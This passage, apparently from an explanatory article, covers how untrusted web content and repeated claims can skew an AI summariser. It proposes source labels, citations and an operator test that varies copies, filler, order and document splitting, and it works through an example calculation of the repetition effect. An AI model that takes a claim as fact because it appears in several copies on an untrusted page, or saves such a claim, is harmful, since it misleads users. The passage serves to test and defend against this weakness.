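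Labels can still help after the system has written a summary. If the summary is labeled as coming from an untrusted page, the system can tell the user so and refuse to save the summary as a fact or base a payment on it.

Citations help the user check the claims. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a review summariser quote a relevant review for every advantage and disadvantage. They point out that the user then has to read the quotations and perhaps count them, because one point may come from a single review and another from many. Citations show only where a claim came from, so seven correct citations on the kettle page could lead to seven copies of the same review.

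### A test that operators can run

An operator can test how well the safeguards work together by changing how the facts arrive while keeping the facts the same. The test should begin with the original web pages or files, because extraction and grouping may remove those changes before the text reaches the model. The operator should also save the text the model receives, to see which stage failed.

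| Version of the input | What changes | What the output should do |
|---|---|---|
| Same input again | Nothing | Stay the same, apart from random variation |
| Copies | One paragraph appears five times | Stay the same |
| Filler | Four neutral paragraphs replace the extra copies | Stay the same |
| Order | The documents appear in reverse | Stay the same |
| Division | One document arrives as four records | Stay the same |
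| Missing claim | The paragraph is gone | Change |

The last version is necessary because a summariser that ignored its documents would pass all the others perfectly.

An output counts as changed if its meaning differs, not just its wording. For the bridge page, a person could check which figure the summary gives, whether it presents the figure as fact or as someone's claim, and whether it mentions the council's lower estimate.

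Suppose the operator tests 200 pages. Compared with the original summary, 40 summaries change with copies and 16 change with filler, including 10 pages on which both versions cause a change. Copies then changed 30 summaries that filler didn't, and filler changed 6 that copies didn't. The effect of repetition is

(30 − 6) / 200 = 12 percentage points

with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 18 points. If no summary had changed in any version, the true rate for pages like these could still be as high as 1.5%.

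The operator should then repeat the test with copies of the opposing claim. If the summaries shift towards whichever claim has more copies, repetition is the likely cause. If they shift towards only one of the claims when it is copied, something else about the paragraph containing that claim may be responsible.

For the division test, both versions should have the same number of slots and the same labels, as in Liu, Zhou and Wang's matched control. The operator should analyse each document order separately, since large opposite effects can nearly cancel out in the average, as they did for Qwen3-8B. The direction of the effect also varied between models, so the operator has to repeat the test after switching models.
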